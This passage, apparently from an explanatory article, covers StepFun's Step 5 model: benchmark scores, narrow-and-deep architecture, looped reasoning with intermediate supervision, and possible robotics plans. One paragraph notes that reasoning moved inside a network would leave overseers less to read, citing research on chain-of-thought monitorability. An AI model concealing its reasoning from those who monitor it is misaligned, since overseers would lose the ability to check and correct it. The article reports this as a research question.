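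Long reasoning also seems to help less with pictures than with mathematics. In *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 in thinking mode an accuracy score of 91. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering, scored 90, ahead of the reasoning model o3 at 87. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 85 with thinking and 82 without. StepFun's own visual reasoning model, Step R1-V-Mini, scored 80. If a model misreads a chart at the start, thinking longer may not help much.

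### Step 5 and reasoning inside the network

郑 reports that one of the main aims of Step 5 was to shorten chains of thought without weakening the reasoning. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, StepFun wanted a model that could take double steps and still get them right.

Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a network with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 layers' worth of consecutive operations before it writes a token. Writing the token and reading it back gives the network another 60. A plain transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so a deeper network has to be narrower to stay the same size. Halving the width allows about four times as many layers.

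Step 5 scored 40 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from 29 for its preview version, according to IT之家. That was the highest score among models with a disclosed size of less than a trillion parameters. The average API cost per task fell by 36%, and EconoTimes' *StepFun Says Step 5 Scores 40, Uses 53% Fewer Output Tokens* (2026) reports that StepFun attributes this mainly to the model's shorter output.

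But IT之家 also reports that Step 5 kept the preview's architecture. If so, the 53% drop in output tokens between the two versions is not evidence about the effect of depth, because both had the same narrow, deep design. The drop is consistent with Zhang's emphasis on post-training data.

Outside research gives some reason to doubt that extra depth helps much. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts examined several open models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) and found that layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first. They found no evidence that the models used more of their depth on problems with more steps. Deeper models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. These findings fit Zhang's admission that depth alone had not solved multi-step reasoning.

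Zhang proposes a loop with intermediate supervision, in which training would gradually increase the number of passes and give the network feedback along the way, not only on the final output. On a three-step problem, for example, the first pass might have to produce the first partial result and the second pass the next one. Without this feedback, the network could learn to do everything it can in the first pass and waste the later ones.

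There is some evidence that looping works. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests improved as it ran more passes. Supervising the passes may be harder, because someone has to decide what the right partial result is after each one, and most problems worth solving have more than one good way to reach the answer. Open-Reasoner-Zero avoided this difficulty by rewarding only the final answer.

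If reasoning moves inside the network, overseers will presumably have less to read. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. Zhang doesn't address this in their reported remarks at Tsinghua. No written account establishes whether Zhang discussed safety or alignment on the podcast, and none records dated forecasts from the interview.

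StepFun's hiring also suggests that robotics may come next. 郑 found the company advertising for robotics researchers in December 2026, although it had not confirmed any move into the field. Its website describes a "reasoning brain" for general-purpose robots that would learn about three-dimensional space and physical contact in simulation and control the robots by writing code. A simulator can check whether a robot has picked up a cup, much as an answer key can be used to check a sum, so the approach that worked for mathematics could also work for robotics. The system would rely heavily on code, though, and Zhang doubts that code is the final way to represent the physical world.
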